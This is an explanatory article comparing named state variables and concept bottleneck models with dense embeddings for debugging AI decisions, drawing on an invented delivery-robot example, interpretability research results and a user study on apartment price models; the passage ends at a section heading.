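# Named state variables and dense embeddings: which makes AI decisions easier to debug

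## What named state variables and dense embeddings are, and what debugging asks of them

An AI system that acts on its surroundings turns its input (camera images, text, sensor readings) into internal quantities and uses them to pick an action. In some systems, these quantities are a few variables with readable names, such as "distance to ball". In most large neural networks, they are long vectors of unnamed numbers learned in training. Researchers have argued since at least the 1970s about how much people can learn from a readable name when they have to find and fix a system's mistakes.

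In an invented example, a robot delivering parcels in an office building stops halfway down an empty corridor one sunny afternoon and stays there for four minutes. Nothing blocks its way, and no alarm goes off. An engineer opens the log to find out why it stopped.

Suppose the robot's choice between driving and stopping depends on three variables. When it stops, the log shows `battery_level` at 81%, `distance_to_person` at 0.4 metres and `floor_wet` at "no". The engineer knows that the robot halts when somebody comes within a metre, but the video shows nobody there. Within a minute she knows that the battery is fine, that the stopping rule worked correctly on the value it received, and that the error is earlier, in whatever turns camera images into a distance. She can replay the log with 5.0 metres in place of 0.4 and watch the robot drive on.

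Now suppose the choice rests on 512 unnamed numbers, which the log shows as 0.13, −1.72, 0.08 and so on. She may find that number 307 was unusually high, but she can't tell from the log what that means. She can search old logs for moments with similar numbers, or train a small second model to guess from the 512 numbers whether a person is near. Both methods take extra work and leave her with a hunch that she still has to test.

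### The terms

The 512 numbers form a *dense embedding*, a learned vector, usually of hundreds or thousands of numbers, whose individual dimensions have no assigned meaning. Figure's *Helix*, a controller for a real humanoid robot, uses one to connect its two parts. Seven to nine times a second, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters takes in the camera image and a command in ordinary language, and condenses everything relevant to the task into a single vector. A network of 80 million parameters combines that vector with its own visual input and outputs movement targets 200 times a second. Training adjusts both parts together by passing the error signal back through the vector, so the vector takes whatever format produces the right movements.

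It would be convenient if one of the 512 numbers happened to stand for people and the engineer only had to find it. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, explains why she usually can't. Groups of neurons that carry unrelated concepts overlap, a condition called polysemanticity, so a single neuron seldom belongs to a single concept. And if she did locate "person" in one network, another network would hold it in some other form. (Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an embedding as a large set of features with few active at once, are an attempt to undo the overlap afterwards.)

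A *named state variable* is an internal quantity that has a human-readable label and that the system's decision depends on. A dashboard reading that doesn't affect the stopping decision doesn't count. When a model has to predict the variable from its input, the variable is called a *concept*. `battery_level` comes straight from a gauge, so it isn't a concept. `distance_to_person` and `floor_wet` are concepts because a network predicts them from images, and those predictions can be wrong in ways a gauge reading can't.

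A *concept bottleneck model* takes an input $x$, predicts concepts $c = g(x)$, and computes the decision $y = f(c)$ from those concepts alone. The idea is older, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave it its present form. One of the paper's models grades arthritis from knee x-rays by first predicting ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. Another identifies 200 species of bird by first predicting 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. Such a model can be made from an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a training penalty when a neuron's output differs from the concept label that people have supplied. The labels no longer have to come from people. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists several later systems in which a language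 model proposes the concepts.

How the two halves learn matters to anyone who later reads the values. Engineers can train $g$ and $f$ separately, with $f$ learning from the true labels. They can train $g$ first and let $f$ learn from its predictions, mistakes included. Or they can train both at once, by minimising

$$L_Y(f(g(x)),\, y^*) + \lambda \sum_j L_j(g_j(x),\, c_j^*)$$

where $y^*$ and $c_j^*$ are the correct decision and the correct value of concept $j$, and each $L$ measures an error. A large $\lambda$ holds the concepts close to their labels. As $\lambda$ shrinks toward zero the labels stop mattering, and what remains is an ordinary network with a narrow layer. In between, training can bend a concept away from its label whenever the bending helps the final answer. That is one source of leakage, meaning information in a concept's value that goes beyond what its name means.

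The engineer's replay works because the decision, by definition, depends on the concepts alone. Many models predict both the concepts and the decision from the image, without using the concepts to make the decision, so overwriting a concept doesn't change the decision. In others, the decision depends on both the concepts and the raw image. Koh and colleagues point out that nobody can change one concept in isolation in these models, because the image still supplies the old information.

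### Four tasks inside debugging

"Debugging" covers at least four tasks: noticing that a decision was wrong, finding the cause, predicting where the fault will recur, and fixing it. A representation that helps with one of these tasks can be useless for another.

The robot's fault was easy to notice because the robot stood still for four minutes. A fault is much harder to notice when the decision comes out right for a bad reason. It then helps to have an internal value that a person or an automatic check can compare with the world while the output still looks fine. A video can contradict a statement like "person at 0.4 metres", but not the value of number 307 in an embedding.

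To locate a cause, the engineer needs parts that she can examine one at a time, and the decision must depend on those parts. To predict where the failure will recur, she also needs the value to keep tracking the thing it is named after, even in conditions that the training data never contained. Otherwise she will predict failures in the wrong places. She can correct one stop by overwriting 0.4 with 5.0, but to prevent the next one she has to change $g$ in a way whose side effects she can foresee.

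In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide the work in much the same way, into fixing known faults, detecting faulty mechanisms behind plausible outputs, and predicting failures before they happen. They say that a claim to have debugged a model requires a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. By their scoring, concept bottleneck models yield claims that a test can prove wrong, *may* yield claims that hold up on repetition, and do not yield predictions of future failures. Sparse autoencoders *may* yield testable claims and predictions, but do not yield claims that hold up on repetition. The scores are judgements from a position paper, with no measurements behind them, but they rate named concepts weakest at predicting failures, which is where the robot's engineer is about to have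 difficulty.

### The case for models that people can read

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A decision-tree node that reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150" has one. The three-variable robot is decomposable, but the 512-number robot is not. A model with anonymous inputs is not decomposable, however simple its arithmetic. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by this and Lipton's other categories. Lipton himself thought decomposability had limited value. A reader can still draw the wrong lesson from a model whose parts all have plain names. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

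*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against training a model that nobody can interpret and then a second model to explain it. The second model cannot match the first everywhere, because the first would then be unnecessary. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and nobody knows which. When something breaks, the engineer has to troubleshoot both models. A model built to be interpretable provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes.

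Rudin's best evidence on debugging comes from her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1%. The predictions improved significantly because the team could interpret the results, correct problems in the data and drop false assumptions about where the data came from. This is one project described by an advocate of interpretable models, but it shows all the steps from noticing a problem to fixing it.

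The grid team also had an advantage that the robot's engineer lacks, because its features meant something before any learning began. Rudin's claim that readable models need not lose accuracy is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, and she concedes that interpretability is much harder even to define in computer vision. The robot starts from pixels, so a neural network as opaque as any other has to turn them into concepts such as `distance_to_person`. A concept bottleneck model is therefore readable only from the concepts onward.

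Companies that build such systems have reasons to use both named variables and embeddings. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system reaches its decisions, but it also recommends letting the data, instead of "brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), learned embeddings connect the components of its driving model, and the model also produces compact structured representations (objects, their attributes, the layout of the road) that allow safety checks while the car is moving.

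### Few dimensions, names, visibility, faithfulness

The robot has only three variables, they have names, the engineer can see them, and so far the names have seemed to match what the variables represent. These four properties are separate, so an experiment that changes several of them at once can't show which one helped.

A designer could reduce the 512 numbers to three without naming any of them. The engineer could then plot all three and spot a sudden jump without knowing what had jumped. Conversely, the bird model of Koh and colleagues has 112 named variables, but by Rudin's figure a person can handle only about seven things at once, give or take two. Hybrids are also common. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes a Waymo research system that splits a street scene into distinct objects, as older systems did, but represents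 each object with a learned vector instead of attributes chosen by a programmer. Balloch built a robot's world model (a network that predicts what will happen next) around named concepts, such as whether a mug is in the microwave. Each concept passes on a small dense embedding, which the model blends from an "active" and an "inactive" version according to the concept's predicted probability. Balloch also adds an unnamed slot for whatever the list of concepts leaves out, since no one can realistically be expected to list everything that matters in a robot's surroundings.

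How much of a model someone can inspect depends on who they are. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used for bail and parole decisions. Its inputs are readable, since they are more than 130 factors that people enter into a survey, but the company keeps the formula secret. Rudin notes that the score doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and thinks many judges may not know this.

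Faithfulness is the easiest property to take for granted. Suppose the robot's makers recorded the training footage at night, in a building where motion sensors switch on the lights, so the corridor was bright when a person stood close by and dim when nobody did. Brightness is far easier to extract from an image than the distance to a human body, so $g$ learned to output a small distance for a bright picture. On new footage from the same building, the variable is nearly always right. But on a sunny afternoon in a corridor with windows, `distance_to_person` is 0.4 metres when nobody is there.

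The engineer is still right that the battery was fine and that the fault lies in $g$. But she trusts the variable's name, so she looks for something that resembles a person, finds a coat stand, and moves it. The next day the robot stops beside another window. Her override is also less safe than it looked. If somebody wrote the stopping rule by hand as a threshold, an override of 5.0 metres lets the robot move. If $f$ learned from the predictions of $g$, then 5.0 went with dim corridors throughout training, and the robot will do whatever it learned to do in the dark. Koh and colleagues warn that interventions in their own method are valid only so far as the predicted concepts match the true ones. They suggest checking the match on held-out data. Night footage from the same building would be a poor check because, as they note in a footnote, a skewed validation set can let a spurious correlation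 pass.

The bottleneck guarantees that the decision went through the number, but not what the number measures. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) respond to Rudin that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that still has to be verified. They distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. "It stopped because a person was near" is a very plausible explanation, but it may not be faithful.

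Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that watching people use explanations can show whether the explanations are faithful. They give the example of a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with it because the odd highlights would put them on guard, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness judged by degree, perhaps for particular tasks or regions of input, rather than as a yes or no. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating faithfulness an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

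Decades earlier, the computer scientist Drew McDermott had made a version of this complaint about hand-written programs. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized programmers for using what he called wishful mnemonics. They labelled a routine UNDERSTAND or a data structure GOAL, then took the label as evidence that the program understood or had goals. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his warning that such a programmer may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested that the programmer rename the routine G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, quotes a related example, in which a program "knows" that happiness is a state of mind until somebody replaces STATE-OF-MIND with G1073.

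The name of a concept in a trained model is better justified than McDermott's UNDERSTAND, because $g$ learned the concept from labelled examples. But the name is justified only as far as those examples distinguish a person from a bright corridor, and the night footage had none that did. The renaming test still works on the robot. If the variable were called G0034, the engineer would see a number that drops before the robot stops, and would have no reason yet to think of people. To find out what changes the number, she could walk up to the robot with the lights off, then switch the lights on in an empty corridor, and read the log after each test.

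## Theory: what a name adds and what a small state leaves out

If `distance_to_person` is renamed `G0034`, the robot's stopping rule still multiplies and adds the same numbers, and the robot stops in the same places. Any help the name gives the engineer therefore doesn't come from a simpler calculation.

Suppose the last step of the robot's decision is linear, as it is in the bird model of Koh and colleagues. The robot multiplies each internal value $h_i$ by a learned weight $w_i$, adds the products and a constant $b$, and stops if the total is above zero:

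$$s = b + w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n$$

Each product $w_ih_i$ is the contribution of one dimension to the score. With six named concepts, the engineer might find that "person near" contributed +3.1 and "floor wet" −0.2, and that the six contributions and the constant add up exactly to the score. With a 512-number embedding, she gets a longer but equally exact list, in which number 307 might have contributed +2.4 and number 12 −0.9. She can quickly sort the list to find the largest entry.

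Then she is stuck, because nothing in the video corresponds to number 307. She can inspect all of the embedding's arithmetic, but its numbers have no names to connect them to the outside world.

### Why unnamed axes are arbitrary

Even the ranking in the engineer's list depends on an arbitrary choice. Think of the embedding as a point in space and of the weights as an arrow. The score depends only on how the point lies relative to the arrow, so turning both together leaves it unchanged. In symbols, a rotation matrix $R$ satisfies $R^\top R = I$, and therefore

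$$(Rw)\cdot(Rh) = w^\top R^\top R\,h = w\cdot h$$

A two-dimensional example shows the consequence. The embedding is $h = (3, 1)$ and the weights are $w = (2, -1)$. We leave out the constant and rotate both vectors by the same angle.

| Turn | Embedding | Weights | Contributions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 1) | (2, −1) | 6 and −1 | 5 |
| 27° | (2.24, 2.24) | (2.24, 0) | 5 and 0 | 5 |
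| 45° | (1.41, 2.83) | (2.12, 0.71) | 3 and 2 | 5 |

With no rotation, dimension 2 counts against stopping. After a 27° rotation it has no effect, and after 45° it counts in favour. These descriptions give the same scores for every possible input, so no experiment on the robot's behaviour could favour one over the others.

In a real network, a linear layer can produce the rotated embedding if it has different weights. Many layers end by setting negative values to zero in each dimension separately, which singles out particular axes but doesn't give them a meaning.

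Concept labels remove the freedom to rotate, because the training penalty ties each number to its own label. Rotating the robot's concepts would turn each number into a blend of distance, wetness and the other concepts, which would raise the penalty.

Labels cost money, so researchers have looked for algorithms that find meaningful axes without them. They hoped for "disentangled" representations, in which each number follows one factor behind the data, such as an object's position or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their theorem concerns two or more independent factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, with density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. There are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ from the possible values of $z$ onto themselves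 such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

Every new factor depends on every old one, yet the two sets have identical statistics.

Suppose brightness and distance vary independently and together produce the robot's footage. By the theorem, two other factors, each a blend of brightness and distance, could have produced exactly the same footage. An algorithm given only the footage cannot determine which pair is real. If the axes it learns match one pair, they will mix the factors of the other. When the factors have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a rotation can blend them without changing that distribution. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones.

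Locatello and colleagues conclude that the search requires assumptions about both the method and the data, not that it is hopeless in practice. If the data are linear mixtures of independent, non-Gaussian factors, the older technique of independent component analysis recovers the factors. It generally can't do so for nonlinear mixtures. Knowing how samples are related, as with successive video frames, can help, and so can labels for some of the factors.

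Sparse autoencoders depend on an assumption of this kind. Their training penalty adds up the absolute values of the features, and that sum changes under rotation. It is 4 for the vector (3, 1) and 4.24 for the same vector turned by 45°, so the penalty favors particular axes. Minimizing it doesn't guarantee that the sparsest axes are also the meaningful ones, because that depends on the data.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. A follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that measures of disentanglement don't always agree on what counts as disentangled. In both papers, better disentanglement didn't seem to reduce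 the number of examples needed to learn later tasks.

### What a small state leaves out

Suppose the robot's makers choose six yes/no concepts. These allow at most $2^6 = 64$ combinations. The robot takes the same action in any two situations with the same combination, however elaborate the rule that maps combinations to actions.

Say that one combination (nobody near, floor dry, door open and so on) covers 20% of all the moments at which the robot has to decide. In half of those moments something is lying on the floor, for which none of the six concepts has a name, and the robot ought to stop. In the other half it ought to drive. Whichever action the rule assigns to this combination, it is wrong in 10% of all cases, so accuracy cannot exceed 90%. In general, the ceiling is

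$$\sum_c P(c)\,\max_a P(a \mid c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of cases with concept vector $c$, and $P(a \mid c)$ is the share of those cases in which $a$ is the right action. Here that is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, if the concepts settle everything else.

Six unnamed yes/no variables would have a ceiling too, so the names don't cause it. A small number of dimensions isn't always harmful either, because a real number can take far more than two values. Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary bird classifier whose information had to pass through 112 unnamed real numbers. It misclassified 17.5% of the birds, compared with 17.3% for a network without the narrow layer. The narrow layer therefore barely reduced accuracy when training determined what the numbers meant.

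Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured a ceiling on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. They described the pictures with eight concepts, such as "clothes", "shoes" and "tops". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all just "tops", so a classifier that sees only the concepts can be right about one of the three at best. Given the true concept values, a classifier reached 60%. That is what one would expect if the concepts sort ten equally common kinds into six groups and the classifier gets one kind right in each. A network without concepts scored 92.68%. (An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 91.19%, which it could only do through leakage.)

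A concept set is complete if, once you know the concepts, the image adds no information about the right answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes this as $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$, where $I$ measures shared information, $Y$ is the answer, $X$ the image and $C$ the concepts. Like Balloch, Espinosa Zarlenga doubts that anyone can list every relevant concept in advance, and adds that labelling is expensive, so real concept sets are usually incomplete. For example, the office robot's makers left out objects on the floor because they didn't think of them.

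### Choosing concepts by their consequences

The ceiling applies to each decision separately, but a robot makes many in a row, and confusing two situations may do no harm until several steps later. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss for agents that learn from rewards. They treat a set of concepts as a *state abstraction*, a rule that groups states with the same concept values.

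Let $Q(s, a)$ be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well from then on, with each later step counting for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before. For two states with the same concept values, compare their $Q$ for every action. The largest difference over all such pairs is the abstraction error $\varepsilon$. If $V^*(s)$ is the total reward under the best possible policy and $V_c(s)$ the total under the best policy that sees only the concepts, then

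$$V^*(s) - V_c(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Raman and colleagues illustrate the choice of concepts with four squares in a loop. An agent can step left, step right or stay, and it earns a reward of 1 on squares 1 and 3 and nothing on squares 2 and 4. If its only concept is "the number is even", it can learn to stay on odd squares and leave even ones, and its total reward averages 9.5. If the concept is "the number is divisible by 3", squares 1, 2 and 4 look the same to the agent, so it has to leave square 1, where it should have stayed, and its average falls to 9.1.

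These totals fit $\gamma = 0.9$, which lets us check the bound. For "even", $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the bound on the loss is correctly 0. For "divisible by 3", $\varepsilon$ is 1.9 and the bound is 380, although no total in this game can exceed 10 and the true loss is at most 0.9. The bound is therefore much better for ranking sets of concepts than for predicting the loss from using a given set. Raman and colleagues say a tighter bound is hard to get, because the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is standard in this theory.

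Their algorithm takes a bank of candidate concepts and a limit on how many to keep, then looks for the subset that leaves the least total difference in $Q$ between states the agent can't tell apart. It needs estimates of $Q$, which typically come from an agent trained beforehand without concepts. The proof that it finds the smallest $\varepsilon$ requires it to start by separating the states whose $Q$ values differ most. Raman and colleagues considered this requirement too pessimistic and relaxed it in their experiments, so the guarantee covers a stricter algorithm than the one they tested.

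They tested it on five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, fetching a key to open a door, playing the video games Pong and Boxing, and dosing insulin for a diabetes patient. The algorithm selected a quarter of the candidate concepts, and they compared it with random selection, selection by variance and a greedy rule. When agents received the true concept values, they earned 159% more reward with the algorithm's selection than with the best alternative on the pole task, 44% more on insulin, 28% more on the key task and 5% more in Boxing. The algorithm did poorly in Pong. When a network had to predict the concepts, the algorithm or a variant that allows for prediction errors performed best or close to best on all four tasks tested.

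The pole task also shows that a good selection of concepts isn't enough. On a scale from 0 to 100, agents with only two concepts scored at most 38, and agents whose concept predictions were 85% accurate scored at most 43. Agents with three concepts and 95% accuracy reached 77.

Raman and colleagues also applied the algorithm to the bird photographs, which come with 312 attributes. It picked the same 112 that earlier researchers had chosen by hand, and with 80 it came within 0.6% of their accuracy. But ranking the attributes by variance alone gave the same selection, so the bird test can't show that relevance to the decision was what mattered.

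### Must readable models be less accurate?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. As an example of the myth, she cites a chart from the American defence research agency DARPA that shows learning methods becoming less accurate as they become easier to explain. The chart is not based on data, and its axes have no units. Her counterexample is a model with three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes and predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS does.

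Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a reason why this might happen often. Many problems may have a large set of different models whose error is close to the minimum, and the larger that set, the more likely it is to include a readable one. They find no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and readability when they count the whole process of cleaning data, fitting, reading the result and starting again. But they concede that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be sparse, particularly when it has to be extremely small. That matters a great deal to anyone who wants a decision to rest on five or six named variables.

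Their case is weaker for images. They list the concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues among the methods that gain interpretability without losing accuracy, but the 2020 results only partly support this. On knee x-rays, a model that learned concepts and arthritis grades together had a typical error of 0.418 in the grade, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. On bird identification, the jointly trained concept model got 19.9% wrong, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. The versions that learned their concepts without using the final answer got 24.0% and 24.3% wrong.

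Missing concepts can't explain the bird result. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, and Kalampalikis and colleagues found that the true attributes identify the species every time. The hard part is reading 112 attributes off a photograph. With an error rate of 3.4% per attribute, the network gets nearly four wrong in the average photograph. The lowest error in identifying species, 16.2%, came from a network that learned to predict the attributes but didn't have to base its decision on them. So the attribute labels helped the network learn, and accuracy fell because the decision had to depend on the attributes alone.

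### Keeping the names and adding capacity

Several later designs try to recover the lost accuracy by letting through more than one number per name. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, blend two learned vectors for each concept, as Balloch's world model does: $c_i^+$ for when the concept is present and $c_i^-$ for when it is absent. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, the blend is

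$$c_i = p_i\,c_i^+ + (1-p_i)\,c_i^-$$

In the bird model, each vector has 16 numbers, so the decision depends on 1,792 numbers, compared with 112 in the older design. A person who sees that the bird has white wings can set $p_i$ to 1, which replaces the blend with $c_i^+$. During training, the program corrects a random quarter of the concepts this way so that the final layer learns to respond to corrections.

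This model identified 77.11% of the birds, compared with 73.41% for a network without concepts and 67.11% for a bottleneck of strict yes/no concepts. In an artificial task called Dot, the question is whether two arrows point in roughly the same direction. Two concepts record which side of a line each arrow points to, but not the exact angles. The yes/no bottleneck scored 48% on this task, and the concept embedding model scored 97%.

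But missing information explains only part of the gap on Dot. The final layer in these models can only compute a weighted sum, which cannot express "one or the other, but not both". On a task called XOR, the yes/no bottleneck scored only 51%, even though two concepts fully determine the answer and a table with four rows would have scored 100%. A table would also do better on Dot, scoring 75% from the true concepts, by a short calculation from the way the arrows are drawn. The vectors gain the remaining 22 points by carrying more than two yes/no facts.

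The axes within each concept are again arbitrary, and its 16 numbers have no names. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the vectors for "has white wings" form two clear groups, one for birds with white wings and one for birds without, and that birds of the same species lie close together within each group. The name fits $p_i$ well, but the vector evidently also contains information about species.

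Another compromise keeps each concept as a single number and adds a *side channel*, a separate set of unnamed numbers that also feeds the decision. Adding one raised the accuracy of Kalampalikis and colleagues' model on the clothing pictures from 57.10% to 92.43%. To keep the model from relying too much on the side channel, they switched it off at random during training. They also measured what share of the model's predictive power came from the concepts, and recommend keeping it above one half. If the share is close to zero, correcting a concept has no effect on the answer. The side channel's output hardly varied for trousers and dresses, which the concepts identify fully, but it varied a great deal for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots. An engineer could use this variation to find the kinds of decision that the named variables don't fully explain.

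Espinosa Zarlenga got 47.61% accuracy from a model that could use only 22 of the bird concepts, and 73.31% from one that also had 500 unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the restricted model isn't worth having, since it explains its decisions with the same 22 concepts and is wrong far more often. This is hard to dispute if only good answers matter, but someone debugging the larger model has no name to look up when the fault is in the 500 numbers.

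*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026), from MIT and Politecnico di Milano, describes a method that takes its concepts from a trained network. A sparse autoencoder splits the network's embedding into features. For each feature, a language model looks at ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, and proposes a name. De Santis and colleagues treat the name as a hypothesis, so they have the language model mark whether the named concept is present in each of up to about a thousand images. They then train a new predictor on those marks and feed its predictions into a sparse linear layer.

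They then tune that layer until five concepts, on average, account for at least 95% of the total size of the contributions. A single prediction can use more than five, although MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* presents five as a limit on every prediction. When the model misdiagnosed one skin image, the largest contributions included "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", which pointed to the wrong cancer. Setting that concept to zero gave the correct diagnosis. The 512-number embedding allows the same exact split into contributions, but with named concepts a dermatologist can look for the nests in the image.

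The table gives accuracy in per cent. The tests used different networks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task and number of concepts | Source | No concepts | Named concepts alone | With added unnamed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 | Koh and colleagues | 82.5 | 75.7 to 80.1 | – |
| Birds, 112 | Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | 73.41 | 67.11 | 77.11 |
| Birds, 112 | Kalampalikis and colleagues | 74.91 | 71.13 | 72.90 |
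| Birds, 22 | Espinosa Zarlenga | – | 47.61 | 73.31 |
| Clothing, 8 | Kalampalikis and colleagues | 92.68 | 57.10 | 92.43 |
| Birds, 278 | De Santis and colleagues | 76.67 | 73.70 | – |
| Skin lesions, 73 | De Santis and colleagues | 79.37 | 72.75 | – |
| Everyday objects (ImageNet), 2,648 | De Santis and colleagues | 76.15 | 72.18 | – |

The method of De Santis and colleagues lowers accuracy by three to seven points, and some leakage remains. Allowing more concepts per decision recovers some of that accuracy. Averaged over limits of 5 to 30 concepts, accuracy on skin lesions rises to 75.51%. This gain is consistent with what Rudin and colleagues concede about sparsity. De Santis told MIT News that a trade-off remains and that uninterpretable models still perform better.

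Rudin could answer that all these comparisons use fixed datasets, and nobody read the concepts and then corrected the data the way her power-grid team did. How much such corrections help depends on how well people find mistakes by reading named variables.

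## Experiments with people who see or edit named variables

Outside work on game-playing agents, most experiments in which people read or edit named variables test whether people get single decisions right, and few test whether they find out what is wrong with the model. The robot's engineer, for example, can overrule a wrong stop after one look at the video without knowing that `distance_to_person` changes with brightness.

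Almost none of these experiments give participants a dense embedding to work with. They usually compare people who see named variables with people who see only the model's answer. If the first group does better, the names may be the reason, or it may just be that the group saw more of the model.

### One price model, visible or hidden

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest of these experiments. It had 3,800 participants in four rounds, and the researchers registered their hypotheses before each round. The version published in 2021 gives the results in dollars, which makes the size of the effects easy to see.

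Participants recruited online guessed what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear regression model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Another used eight inputs, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants could see the model's weights and others could not. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

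All participants could read the same eight named values for every apartment, whichever model they had. The names were therefore the same for all groups, which differed only in how many inputs the model used and whether participants could see its arithmetic.

In the first round, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The table shows the averages for the ten new apartments that had ordinary layouts.

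| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
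| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw two weights predicted the model's prices much better than the other groups did. People who saw eight weights did worst, even compared with those who saw none. Understanding the small model didn't make people follow it more closely, although everyone would have done better on these apartments by copying its price. The errors in people's own estimates differed by at most $16,000, about 1% of the average price, between the four groups with a model.

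Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the last two apartments to test whether people could catch a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment, so the researchers picked a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and invented another with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced both far too high. The researchers expected people who could see the $350,000 figure to correct for it better.

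People who could see the model's weights made worse estimates than people who couldn't. For the invented apartment, the two groups with visible weights gave average estimates of $1.48 million and $1.38 million, while the two groups with hidden weights gave $1.36 million and $1.25 million. That apartment has no true price, but a lower estimate is clearly more sensible. The two-bathroom apartment had really been sold, and people with visible weights were further from its sale price than people with hidden weights. People with no model were closest to the sale price.

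A second round with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten gave much the same results. In a third round, about 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before seeing the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible explanations, anchoring and information overload. People who could work out the model's price had just entered a number that was far too high, and it was still on the screen when they made their own estimate, so it may have anchored them. People with the closed box had entered a lower number because they assumed the model would take the odd layout into account. Alternatively, people who saw so many numbers may not have noticed the bathrooms.

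The fourth round, with 800 people, left out the step of guessing the model's price, so nobody had such an anchor. Half the participants also saw a message that marked the odd apartments as possible outliers. Without the message, people with visible weights valued the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million and people with hidden weights at $1.32 million. With the message, both groups said $1.27 million. An even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, produced the same pattern. Visible weights therefore did harm even without the anchor, but not when a message drew people's attention to the odd apartment. This is consistent with overload, though the researchers didn't record what people looked at or thought.

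The message also helped people whose model was hidden, although it contained information only about the apartment and not about the model. In this experiment the researchers knew which apartments were unusual. A working system would need to detect unusual inputs itself, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to do this.

The researchers found the model's fault by reading its weights, so these results don't show that visible weights are bad for debugging. They saw that $350,000 per bathroom made no sense in a small apartment, and designed the test cases around it. They had time and a reason to look for a fault, while the participants were trying to guess a price. If anything, seeing the weight hindered the participants when they were looking at a single wrong price.

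### Phishing emails and sparrows

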